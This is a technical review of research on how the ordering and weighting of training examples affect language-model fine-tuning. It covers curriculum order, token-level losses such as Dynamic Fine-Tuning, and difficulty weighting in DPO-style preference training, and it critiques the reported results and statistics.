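In *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on the same 20,000 mathematics problems. They sorted the problems from easy to hard and from hard to easy, using ten measures of difficulty, and also shuffled them. Neither order was better in every case. With problems sorted by the number of reasoning steps, Llama3.1-8B solved 70.9% of a set of school word problems after training hard-first, 60.4% after training easy-first and 62.5% after training on shuffled problems.

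Much of the variation may be luck. The two directions both scored about 65% on the same test when the problems were sorted by how complicated their notation was. When the team divided that ordering into three tiers and shuffled the problems within each tier, easy-first scored 68.0% and hard-first 58.4%. Slightly coarser sorting seems unlikely to explain a gap of almost ten points. Each test had 512 problems, and the team reports no repeat runs and made 150 comparisons between the two directions, not counting the tiered versions.

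The study's explanations also conflict. In the introduction, Jia and colleagues write that harder tasks often favour hard-first. In their results for measures of problem difficulty, they write that hard-first generally does better on simpler test sets and easy-first on harder ones. The labels can be confusing too. When the study ranks problems by the model's confidence in its top choice, the "reverse" order starts with those on which the model is most confident, which most people would call the easy ones.

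In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) avoided some of these problems by generating arithmetic and logic puzzles whose difficulty they controlled. They trained models from three families, by fine-tuning and by reinforcement learning, and compared easy-first, hard-first, mixed and uniform sampling with the same number of updates. No order gave a consistent gain. For example, they trained Llama3.2-1B on arithmetic problems with one to five steps and tested it on problems with eleven or more. It solved 3% of the test problems before training, 27% after uniform sampling and 28% after an easy-first order. Mordig and colleagues allow that order might affect how fast a model learns rather than how well it finally performs, which would fit Wu and colleagues' results with short training.

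*Curriculum Learning as Transport* (Shin and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) reports a result more favourable to easy-first. The experiments used 12 artificial tasks, made harder in 33 ways, and three lengths of training, mostly with small, previously untrained models. Both orders showed the model the same total amount of each difficulty level. On the hardest level, easy-first beat hard-first in 92 of 99 conditions. It also beat a constant mix of the same examples on that level, so the gain did not come just from seeing more of the useful examples.

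The order of the examples hardly changed overall accuracy. With medium-length training, easy-first scored 72.1% on the hardest level, compared with 66.1% for sampling all levels equally. Across all levels, the scores were 79.7% and 79.2%. An easy-first order ends with hard examples and a hard-first order ends with easy ones, so each model may simply have done best on the kind of example it was trained on last. Shin and Alvarez-Melis found much weaker effects when they fine-tuned pretrained models on real data, which may be why Mordig and colleagues found none.

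Some developers test different orders of training examples and keep the one that works best. *mR3* (2025), which trains reward models in many languages, compared random, easy-first and hard-first orders, with and without English first, and adopted easy-first because it scored best on held-out data.

In pretraining, a model may see each text only once. For *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) pretrained more than 200 models to compare easy-first orders with random ones. The better easy-first orders matched the accuracy of random order in 18% to 45% fewer steps, but a strict easy-to-hard order lost most of its lead by the end of training. The researchers also trained a new model on the texts that an easy-first model had seen before it reached its best performance, this time in shuffled order. The new model beat the random baseline but not the ordered version, so the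 benefit came partly from leaving out the hardest text and partly from the order.

Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, sorted texts by the variety of their verbs, from low to high. When they reversed this order in one run with a small model, much of the original order's accuracy advantage disappeared. The differences between sorted and random text shrank as models grew, and were slight by 410 million parameters. Sorting texts by a measure of difficulty also sorts them by subject. When they ordered texts by word frequency, for instance, computer code tended to come early and general web pages late. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of training on code first.

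The learning rate may also matter. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) studies when to add carefully chosen mathematical text during pretraining, not how to order examples by difficulty. Mixing that text in early worked better when the learning rate fell steadily, but saving it all for the end worked better when the rate stayed constant. Only the learning rate schedule had changed, and the reversal appeared in every set-up the team tried. Zhang and colleagues used a constant learning rate in their pretraining runs. Many developers lower the rate towards the end of training, when an easy-first order reaches the hard examples, so the model would learn less from those examples than it would at a constant rate.

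## When a language model is fine-tuned, should unlikely words count more or less?

In fine-tuning, developers can choose how much weight to give each token in a training example. Most tokens in a worked solution are easy to predict from the text before them, but a few are surprising, and these weights determine how much the model learns from those few.

### One family of losses

Li, Qiu and colleagues write the main options as a single family of losses, (1 − p^α)/α. Here p is the probability the model gives to the token in the training answer, and α is a number the developer chooses. The loss approaches the ordinary loss, −log p, as α approaches 0, and equals 1 − p when α = 1.

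The push on a token is the size of the gradient at its raw score. The loss changes with p at the rate −p^(α−1), and p rises with the raw score at the rate p(1 − p). Multiplying the two gives a push of p^α(1 − p):

| α | Loss | Push at p = 0.05 | Push at p = 0.5 | Push at p = 0.9 | Largest push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | −log p | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.10 | p near 0 |
| 1 | 1 − p | 0.048 | 0.25 | 0.09 | p = 0.5 |
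| 10 | (1 − p^10)/10 | almost 0 | 0.0005 | 0.035 | p = 0.91 |

Raising α from near 0 to 1 removes most of the push on unlikely tokens but barely changes the push on likely ones. At α = 1, tokens of intermediate probability therefore get the strongest push, so this setting is not the reverse of ordinary training.

Suppose an answer has 100 tokens, of which 80 have p = 0.9, ten have p = 0.5 and ten have p = 0.05. In ordinary training, the ten unlikely tokens get 42% of the total push. With α = 1 they get 5%, and with α = 10 they get almost nothing. These shares matter more than the absolute sizes in the table, because most of these teams train with a version of Adam, which largely cancels any change that shrinks all gradients by the same factor.

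### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

The loss with α = 1 became popular through Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which Wu, Zhou and colleagues published in August 2025. They arrived at it by rewriting ordinary fine-tuning as reinforcement learning.

Imagine that the model writes its own answers and gets a reward of 1 if it happens to reproduce the training answer exactly, and 0 otherwise. If the model gives that answer a probability of 0.001, about one attempt in a thousand succeeds. For the average update to equal that of ordinary fine-tuning, the one success has to count a thousand times. In general it has to count 1/p times:

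−∇ log p(training answer) = average over the model's own answers of [reward × (1/p) × (−∇ log p)]

Wu, Zhou and colleagues argue that the factor 1/p makes unlikely answers count far too much, which destabilises training and makes the model overfit to rare exact matches. With a one-line code change, they multiply the loss by p so that every training answer earns the same reward. They treat this p as a fixed number during the update, which gives the same gradient as the loss 1 − p.

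The derivation concerns whole answers, but DFT applies the weight to each token separately, because the probability of a whole answer is usually too small to work with. When the team weighted by the whole answer's probability instead, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 15.75 on five mathematics tests, about the same as before training.

The results were much better with token weights. The team fine-tuned five models on 100,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 15.92 before training, 18.01 after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.58 after DFT. DFT stayed ahead at all four learning rates they tried, so a badly chosen rate does not explain the gap. Ordinary fine-tuning made some models worse on the hardest tests. It lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 2024 AIME, an American competition, from 6.68 to 2.48, while DFT raised it to 8.56. By October 2026, *Facts Don't Speak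 Louder than Words* (2026) described both losses as widely used.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues inverted focal loss because they think models now memorise too much. Their training curves make it hard to accept this as the main reason for DFT's advantage. DFT passed ordinary fine-tuning's best final score within 20 steps, when the model had seen about 5,000 problems and can hardly have memorised much.

Two other results support this. Li, Qiu and colleagues found that on mathematics, a model trained with the loss 1 − p gave the training tokens a higher average probability than one trained with the ordinary loss, so by that measure it fitted the training text more closely. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) traces some of the reported weaknesses of fine-tuning to too little training. After a single pass through long mathematical solutions, its models transferred their skills poorly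 to other subjects, but with longer training several got worse on those subjects and then recovered.

### Both directions on mathematics

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?*, compared both directions with ordinary training. They fine-tuned six models on 20,000 mathematics problems and averaged the scores on five tests:

| Model | Untrained | Focal weight | Ordinary | DFT |
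|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.90 | 3.16 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 1.18 | 1.29 | 4.34 | 7.21 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.23 | 2.71 | 8.75 | 15.67 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 14.63 | 3.27 | 15.47 | 29.30 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.42 | 5.95 | 20.95 | 35.04 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 17.06 | 4.27 | 19.25 | 28.41 |

DFT scored highest on every model, followed by ordinary training and then the focal weight, which left all three Qwen models far worse than before training. In the 100-token example, a focal weight of 1 − p would give the ten unlikely tokens 73% of the push, compared with 42% in ordinary training and 5% in DFT, so scores fell as the unlikely tokens' share rose.

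The two weights in the table are not equally strong, but the team also ran a closer comparison. They measured the gap between the raw score of the right token and that of the highest-scoring alternative. A gap of 1 means that the right token is about 2.7 times as likely. One rule kept full weight on tokens with a gap above a chosen threshold and faded out those below it. The other did the reverse, with the same threshold and rate of fading. With a threshold of 1, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 65.98 on the MATH-500 test under the first rule and 28.75 under the second. With thresholds of 3 and 5, the difference was about 24 points. The comparison is still imperfect, because fading at the same rate may not remove the same number of tokens under each rule.

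The same team's preferred rule gives less weight to both very likely and very unlikely tokens. It had the best average on five of the six models, but it beat DFT by only 0.6 to 2.5 points on those five.

Most of the harm seems to come from the least likely tokens. Li, Qiu and colleagues kept the ordinary loss but dropped every token with p below 0.2. Qwen2.5-Math-7B then averaged 38.16, compared with 36.51 for the loss 1 − p and 22.67 for ordinary training. Among the tokens it keeps, this rule still gives more weight to the less likely ones. *ProFit* (2026) similarly reports that training only on low-probability tokens did worse than ordinary fine-tuning, while leaving them out did better.

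### How large the advantage is

Other teams have found a smaller advantage for DFT. In *GFT*, Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026) also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 100,000 problems from the same collection. DFT scored 64.35 on their MATH test, close to the 64.89 that Wu, Zhou and colleagues had reported for MATH-500. But ordinary fine-tuning scored 60.66, compared with 43.76 in the earlier paper. On Minerva Math, a set of university-level science problems, ordinary fine-tuning scored slightly higher than DFT, at 23.99 against 23.75. The test sets and settings were not identical, but the comparison suggests much of the original gap came from a weak result for ordinary fine-tuning.

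The test method may also have favoured DFT. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model picks tokens. At temperature 1 it draws each token according to its probabilities, and at 0 it always takes the likeliest. Wu, Zhou and colleagues tested mathematics at temperature 1, as did Li, Qiu and colleagues. If a solution has 300 tokens and each draw has a 1% chance of ruining it, only about 5% of solutions survive. If the chance is 0.1%, about 74% survive. A model can therefore score much higher by giving more probability to its likeliest tokens, without learning any new mathematics.

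DFT makes models more certain. *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that a model trained with DFT eventually puts all the probability on the most common continuation in the data. Suppose that at some point in a solution, half the training answers continue with "so", 30% with "thus" and 20% with "hence". A model trained the ordinary way ends up using the words in those proportions, while one trained with DFT writes "so" every time.

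Two experiments fit this explanation. Wu, Zhou and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B write its own solutions, kept about 140,000 that reached the right answer, and fine-tuned the model on them. The model averaged 23.97 with ordinary weights and 35.43 with DFT, although it could already write all of these solutions. Li, Qiu and colleagues trained a model on only the most likely tenth of the tokens, and it clearly beat a model trained the ordinary way on all of them. The model can have learned little new from those tokens. A test at temperature 0 would show how much of the advantage remains when certainty no longer helps.

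### Where the rule loses

Wu, Zhou and colleagues found that their own method, DFT, lowered accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into a search engine, from 31.24% to 30.14%. Ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 36.62%. They explain that DFT reinforces answers that already have a high probability under the model. If the model gives the right surname a probability of 0.02, ordinary fine-tuning pushes that probability up with a strength of 0.98, and DFT does so with a strength of 0.02.

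The contrast between mathematics and lettering puzzles described earlier comes from a systematic search for such reversals, in which Li, Qiu and colleagues used 8 pretrained models, 27 benchmarks and 7 domains. For three of the domains, the results for every model were:

| Domain and model | Average probability before training | Score with −log p | Score with 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Llama3.1-8B | 0.80 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
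| Mathematics, DeepSeekMath-7B | 0.76 | 11.1 | 19.1 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.80 | 17.0 | 32.8 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Medicine, Llama3.2-3B | 0.50 | 38.0 | 36.3 |
| Medicine, Llama3.1-8B | 0.53 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.56 | 35.1 | 35.0 |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.59 | 33.6 | 33.8 |
| Lettering puzzles, Llama3.2-3B | 0.01 | 1.1 | 0 |
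| Lettering puzzles, Llama3.1-8B | 0.01 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Lettering puzzles, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Lettering puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.07 | 35.2 | 0 |

Only one of the four models learned the puzzles to any useful degree, so the exact-match scores for the other three are not very informative. A measure that gives credit for nearly correct strings produces similar results. On that measure, which runs from 0 to 100, Qwen2.5-7B scored 45 before training, 82 after ordinary fine-tuning and 10 after training with 1 − p. The team tested the puzzles at temperature 0, so random sampling can't explain the low score.

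The effect went in the same direction in a more practical setting, where they taught two models to follow instructions in seven languages that language models handle poorly, including Wolof, Yoruba and Nepali. The ordinary loss, −log p, won all 14 comparisons. Llama3.1-8B averaged 7.1 before training, 11.5 with 1 − p and 16.1 with −log p.

A developer may also care about what a model forgets. *iSDFT* (2026) compares eight methods on general benchmarks after fine-tuning on science and tool use, and identifies DFT as the one whose scores fell, with median changes of −3.6 and −4.7 points in two sets of 12 evaluations. One would expect less forgetting if, as Wu, Zhou and colleagues suggest, DFT keeps a model in line with its earlier training.

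### What the derivation leaves open

The factor 1/p appears in the rewritten update whatever the training data are. Cancelling it helped with algebra problems but hurt with search-engine questions and lettering puzzles, so the derivation alone can't settle whether unlikely words should count more or less. It shows how ordinary fine-tuning differs from one kind of reinforcement learning, but not whether the difference is harmful.

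The factor also doesn't make the actual updates explode. Ordinary fine-tuning trains on the given answer directly, without waiting for the model to produce it one time in a thousand, so the push on a token's raw score is 1 − p, which never exceeds 1. Gan and colleagues start from the same formula and describe the problem as "gradient explosion", but their remedy is to multiply by p only when p is below a threshold. They leave the other tokens alone so that the model can still learn new knowledge. Both teams' remedies are compatible with the algebra.

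Li, Qiu and colleagues offer a theorem on whether unlikely tokens should count more or less. It compares how fast each loss raises the model's probability of producing the truly correct token at the first step of training. The theorem covers two extremes. One is a model that knows nothing and gives every token the same probability. The other is a strong model that, for at least 70% of tokens, gives at least 55% of its probability to the correct token and the training token combined.

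For the ignorant model, the ordinary loss is faster unless nearly all the training tokens are wrong. For the strong model, the ordinary loss is also faster when every training token is right, but 1 − p is faster once enough of them are wrong. The ordinary loss pushes at least as hard as 1 − p on every token. The harder push helps when the training token is right, but when it is wrong, it takes more probability away from the correct token, and a strong model starts with more probability there. For example, if 1 − p falls behind by one unit on each right token and gains four on each wrong one, it comes out ahead once more than 20% of the tokens are wrong.

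So the theorem supports the claim that a strong model benefits from ignoring unlikely tokens if enough of them are mistakes, which is narrower than the claim that strong models should trust themselves. In an appendix, Wu, Zhou and colleagues similarly suggest that DFT might work because it avoids fitting noisy data. When they switched to cleaner solutions, written by a stronger model and checked for correct answers, the gap between DFT and ordinary fine-tuning shrank from 13.6 points to 9.0. But they also trained for three passes instead of one, which may explain part of the change.

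An experiment with OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science quiz, tests the role of mistakes more directly. Li, Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, which already answered 82% of the questions correctly. Trained on the original labels, it scored 95.0% with the ordinary loss and 93.4% with 1 − p. After the team corrupted some of the labels, it scored 27.0% with the ordinary loss and 91.6% with 1 − p. The model and the questions were the same, so the wrong labels must have reversed which loss did better. The fall to nearly the level of guessing is surprising because the team describes the corruption as small.

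They label the clean version "model-weak" and the noisy one "model-strong". Those terms are strange for a single model that could already give most of the answers before fine-tuning, and the labels put each version at the end of their scale that fits the rule that won on it.

### Predicting the better loss

The average probability before training is a good predictor of which loss does better in the 12 cases in the table. The loss 1 − p did better in every case above 0.75, and the ordinary loss did better in every case below 0.1. Even the small differences among the four models in medicine follow the pattern. As the average rose from 0.50 to 0.59, the advantage of 1 − p went from −1.7 points to −1.3, −0.1 and +0.3. The theory would predict this order, although four models could fall into it by luck, and the two with the lower averages are both Llama models while the two with the higher averages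 are both Qwen.

The average predicts less well how much a model will gain. Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B both had an average of 0.80 on mathematics, yet 1 − p beat the ordinary loss by 4 points on the first and 16 on the second. The average is also a poor guide to ability, because a model can predict most words of a solution it is reading without being able to write one. Llama3.1-8B solved under 1% of the problems before fine-tuning, despite its average of 0.80.

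A more serious weakness is that the average probability can't distinguish a model that doesn't know the answers from a data set that has them wrong, and those two cases need opposite rules. A good model gives wrong labels low probabilities, so corrupting the labels in OpenBookQA must have lowered the average. A lower average is supposed to favour the ordinary loss, but with the corrupted labels 1 − p won by more than 60 points. Li, Qiu and colleagues concede that predicted probability is an imperfect measure of capability and call for better ones.

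In the earlier test of increasingly large models, which covered general instruction-following, judges preferred the answers of the model trained with 1 − p in 41.0% of comparisons at 3 billion parameters, 49.6% at 7 billion and 57.5% at 14 billion. This trend may not be due to size alone. The team says that only the size changed, but according to their appendix they also cut the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 1 × 10⁻⁶ and the batch size from 8 to 2 as the models grew. In preliminary runs they had seen little effect from the learning rate. The two models compared at each size had the same settings, so the individual comparisons are fair.

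The amount of data also matters. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* tested DFT on artificial arithmetic problems, measuring difficulty by the number of operations. As mentioned earlier, DFT did better when there were too few problems for their difficulty. With more problems, its progress levelled off and ordinary fine-tuning overtook it. A rule based only on average probability would not predict this, because adding more problems of the same kind doesn't change the average. The amount of data may also explain why DFT failed on the lettering puzzles, which were very hard but came with 40,000 training examples.

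Neither this study nor the one by Jia and colleagues used the average to predict which loss would work better before training and then tested the prediction. The test would take little compute, because measuring the average requires a single pass over the data.

Some researchers now try to avoid choosing one direction for a whole data set. *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (2026) uses a similar family of losses but sets the emphasis at each token according to the entropy of the model's predictions. Weighting by p alone gives a training token with p = 0.02 the same weight whether the model is unsure, spreading the other 98% over hundreds of words, or confident, putting 97% on a single word. Entropy separates the two cases, but it can't show whether the confident model or the training answer is wrong.

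## When a model learns from preferences, should hard comparisons count more or less?

A preference pair can be hard in more ways than a single token can, because it involves two answers. The model may favour the rejected answer, it may barely tell the two apart, or the labeller may have found them almost equally good. Researchers call all of these hard or difficult pairs, and some recommend training on them more while others recommend training on them less.

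### How DPO weights pairs

DPO scores an answer by how much more likely the model has become to write it since training began. It keeps a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, and computes

implicit reward = β × log(probability under the current model / probability under the reference model)

where β is a constant that the developer chooses. The implicit reward gap, m, is the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's. DPO turns it into a probability that the chosen answer is better, p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)), and uses the loss −log p. Suppose that β is 0.1 and that training has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one. The gap is then 0.1 × log 4, or 0.14, and p is 0.53.

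The loss is −log p, so the push on a pair is again 1 − p. A pair with p = 0.2, which the model ranks wrongly, gets four times the push of a pair with p = 0.8.

This tilt towards misranked pairs is absent at the start of training. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pre-DPO* that the current and reference models are then identical, so p is 0.5 for every pair and all pairs get the same push. A pair becomes misranked in this sense only if training moves the model the wrong way on it.

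### FocalPO

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) reversed focal loss for preference pairs in *FocalPO*, multiplying the DPO loss by p^γ so that pairs the model misranks count for less. They tested two models on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's, and on Arena-Hard, a similar test with 500 harder prompts. Judge models tend to favour long answers, so AlpacaEval also reports a length-corrected win rate. The table includes SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model.

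| Model | Method | AlpacaEval 2, win rate | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Instruct-8B | DPO | 47.5 | 48.2 | 33.1 |
| Llama-3-Instruct-8B | SimPO | 47.5 | 53.7 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3-Instruct-8B | FocalPO | 49.8 | 54.7 | 34.6 |
| Mistral-Base-7B | DPO | 18.6 | 20.6 | 16.4 |
| Mistral-Base-7B | SimPO | 21.4 | 21.5 | 17.0 |
| Mistral-Base-7B | FocalPO | 20.1 | 22.5 | 17.1 |

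FocalPO beat DPO on all six scores and SimPO on five, but most of the differences are small. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, so a score near 34% has a standard error of about two points, which is more than FocalPO gained on that benchmark with either model.

Their reason for the reversal was a finding in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) that DPO rarely corrects a pair that the starting model ranks wrongly. Chen and colleagues counted a pair as correctly ranked if the model was at least as likely to write the chosen answer as the rejected one. On common data sets, most models trained on preferences ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly. Zephyr-7B-DPO, for example, ranked 54% correctly after an adjustment for answer length, whereas perfect training would typically have given about 98%. Chen and colleagues also proved that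 even a mild error in the reference model's ranking can make it almost impossible for DPO to correct the pair.

But Chen and colleagues measured rankings by the probabilities themselves, while the weights in DPO and FocalPO depend on how much those probabilities have changed during training. Suppose that the reference model is 1,000 times as likely to write the rejected answer as the chosen one, and that training cuts this to 10 times. With β at 0.1, p rises to 0.61. DPO now treats the pair as correctly ranked and gives it less weight than at the start, although the model is still 10 times as likely to write the rejected answer. Liu and colleagues describe the uncorrected errors as ones that the implicit reward made before training, but the implicit reward is zero for every answer at that point. So DPO may fail to correct these pairs because it lowers their weight too soon, which would be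 a reason to give them more weight.

Even without this mix-up, the finding would not show whether hard pairs should count more or less. If a model rarely learns from certain pairs, a developer could respond by giving them less weight or more. It is also unclear how much correcting the model's rankings of those pairs would matter, because Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training but moved in opposite directions once the model was far from the reference model.

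### How far FocalPO reverses DPO

Liu and colleagues also tested weighting the pairs in each direction. Multiplying the DPO loss by (1 − p)^γ with γ = 1, which focuses on wrongly ranked pairs, did worse than DPO. Multiplying it by p^γ with γ = 0.05, which focuses on correctly ranked pairs, did better than DPO.

The two versions differ greatly in strength. Differentiating −p^γ log p with respect to the reward gap gives a push of

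(1 − p) p^γ (1 + γ log p)

and the same calculation for the other version, with γ = 1, gives (1 − p)(1 − p − p log p).

| Loss | Push at p = 0.1 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 | Push at 0.2 / push at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on wrong pairs, γ = 1 | 1.02 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 11.9 |
| DPO | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 4.0 |
| Focus on right pairs, γ = 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 3.5 |

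The version that focuses on wrong pairs triples DPO's tilt towards them, while FocalPO reduces it by about an eighth. FocalPO still pushes about three and a half times as hard on a misranked pair at p = 0.2 as on a correctly ranked one at p = 0.8. By the formula, its push is largest at p ≈ 0.10, where the model favours the wrong answer by nine to one, although Liu and colleagues write that it is largest for reward gaps close to zero. So the experiment compared a tilt towards hard pairs much stronger than DPO's with one slightly weaker than DPO's, and did not include a tilt towards easy pairs.

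A fairer test would have used a weaker focal weight. At γ ≈ 0.15, (1 − p)^γ shifts emphasis toward hard comparisons, relative to DPO, about as much as FocalPO shifts it toward easy ones. Raising FocalPO's γ to 1 instead would not have worked, because the gradient would reverse when p is below 0.37 and teach the model to prefer the rejected answer. Treating the weight as a constant when computing the gradient, as Dynamic Fine-Tuning does, avoids this reversal.

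The changes are even smaller in practice if p stays near 0.5. Liu and colleagues set β to 0.01 for Mistral, so the log of the probability ratio between the two answers has to shift by 100 before p reaches 0.73. FocalPO lowers the ratio of the push at p = 0.4 to the push at p = 0.7 only from 2.0 to 1.9. So small a change is probably not the whole reason for the higher scores.

Pan and colleagues come closer to a real reversal. They train a model with DPO or SimPO, then go back to the starting model and train it again with DPO, using the first run's result as the reference model. A pair that ended the first run with a reward gap of 1 begins the second with a push of 0.73, while a pair that ended at −1 begins with 0.27. Pairs that were easy to learn therefore get more weight, at least early on. Across four models, this raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by an average of 2.5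 points and the Arena-Hard score by 2.6. But the push on easy pairs stays above one half until the model catches up with the first run, so the gain may come partly from training harder on most of the data.

### Dropping the hard pairs

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) remove hard pairs altogether. They split the data in half at random, train a model with DPO on each half, and compute each model's DPO loss on the other half. They do this three times and take each pair's average loss, called the validation loss, as its difficulty. This ranking seems to reflect a stable property of the pairs, because in 40 runs with four models and different samples of the data, the models learned 300 test pairs in much the same order.

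Their method, Selective DPO, keeps the half of the pairs with the lowest validation loss in UltraFeedback, a widely used set of about 60,000 pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, it raised Mistral-7B's win rate from 12.5% with ordinary DPO to 28.9%, and Llama-3-8B's from 15.5% to 25.3%. Gao and colleagues advertise these gains as 9 to 16 points. With answer length controlled, the gains were 12.0 and 6.7 points, and they acknowledge that the method favours longer answers. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the hard ones.

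They argue that hard pairs exceed the model's capacity. They also tested three other explanations on Mistral-7B, using a smaller data set of about 7,000 pairs. One was that training on sorted data makes the model forget the easy pairs when it reaches the hard ones, but mixing random pairs into every batch didn't help. Another was a bad learning rate, but neither raising nor lowering it removed the drop in performance.

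The remaining explanation was that the labels were wrong. Gao and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the hardest 40% of pairs, and performance still dropped. This rules out that nearly all the hard labels were wrong, but many still could have been. If 30% of them were wrong, swapping every pair would correct those and make the other 70% wrong. Correcting labels with a separate reward model is a better test, although a reward model makes mistakes too. This correction raised Mistral's win rate only from 12.5% to 13.1%.

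The paper's own examples suggest that label quality matters. An appendix describes the most difficult pairs as likely mislabelled, conceptually complex, or unlike the rest of the data. One of these prompts asks whether a sentence about paying for World Cup tickets follows from a text. The response labelled as preferred is an excited ramble about passports that never answers the question, and the rejected response is "Yes." In the three easiest pairs, the rejected answers are written in a similar gushing style. A model that has learned from the rest of the data to avoid that style will get the World Cup pair "wrong". Validation loss measures how far a pair disagrees with the rest of the data, and a pair can disagree because it is difficult or because its label is bad.

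The best evidence for the capacity explanation comes from models of different sizes. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5 models on the smaller data set, from easy pairs to hard ones. They estimated that the 3B model performed best after 64% of the data, the 7B model after 71% and the 14B model after 81%. If hard pairs were only mislabelled, a larger model should not benefit from more of them, though they might harm it less.

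This trend seems to conflict with the one that Li, Qiu and colleagues found in fine-tuning, where larger models did better when unlikely tokens counted for less. The idea that a strong model should trust its own judgement fits the fine-tuning result, while the idea that a strong model can cope with harder material fits this one. Both trends could be real, since the studies used different losses and different measures of difficulty.

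Dropping hard pairs also had a drawback. Pairs of middling difficulty were often correctly labelled but required arithmetic or translation between languages such as Japanese and Filipino. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, Mistral scored 30.4% after ordinary DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Some of the fall came from answers in the wrong format. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%.

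### Keeping only the hard pairs

In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) do the reverse. They use a Llama-3 model that has already been through preference training to compute the implicit reward gap for every pair, then train a second model on the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for four data sets. This second model scored 2.6% before DPO.

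| Data set | Smallest gaps, 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

The selected pairs beat random ones by about one point on every data set. A random tenth also did nearly as well as all the pairs, and on Skywork it did better, so choosing hard pairs explains only a little of the good result with 10% of the data. When the team trained separate reward models, the selected pairs again beat random ones on all four data sets, but training on all the pairs beat the selected pairs on three.

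Qi and colleagues argue that pairs with a gap near zero give the strongest push. This holds only if no gap is negative, because the push in DPO is 1 − p, which keeps rising as the gap falls below zero. They say well-aligned data has no negative gaps, but they rank pairs by the signed gap, so any pairs with negative gaps come first. If at least a tenth of the pairs have negative gaps, the method selects only pairs that the model misranks.

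The calculation also describes the push on the model that measured the gaps. The model trained on the selected pairs starts with p = 0.5 for every pair, so at first a selected pair pushes it no harder than any other pair would. Pairs with small gaps may still be more informative, but the formula does not explain why.

Results on SHP suggest that the very hardest pairs are not the best to train on. Reward models trained on the hardest 5%, 10% and 15% of pairs scored 62.8%, 70.6% and 71.1%, compared with 70.1% for all pairs. The 5% model may have scored poorly because it had too few pairs or because too many of them were mislabeled.

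Qi and colleagues report that their method beat Selective DPO, but the comparison is weak evidence about the version Gao and colleagues published. They describe Selective DPO as choosing pairs with a large policy margin and low reward-model uncertainty, which is not the original procedure. They also kept 10% of the data instead of half, and Gao and colleagues had warned that keeping too few pairs would limit training to the simplest ones.

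### Learning from near-ties in another way

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) agree that hard pairs are bad for DPO but think discarding them is wasteful. They measure difficulty by the rating margin, the difference between the scores a language model gave the two answers when the data set was built. A small margin means a near-tie. When they trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on three samples of 5,000 pairs each, the win rate fell as the margins got smaller.

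Near-ties can cause a problem called likelihood displacement, in which DPO lowers the probability of both answers. The loss depends only on the difference between their implicit rewards, so it can fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely, provided that the rejected answer falls further. Pang and colleagues therefore use DPO for the easy pairs, in order of decreasing margin. They then fine-tune the model on the chosen answers from the 7,387 UltraFeedback pairs with margins below 0.5. They call the method MixDPO. On AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the results were:

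| Method | Llama-3-8B, length-controlled | Llama-3-8B, win rate | Mistral-7B, length-controlled | Mistral-7B, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 3.7 | 10.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| DPO | 9.4 | 16.8 | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| Selective DPO | 8.9 | 30.4 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| MixDPO | 14.4 | 36.7 | 7.7 | 6.7 |

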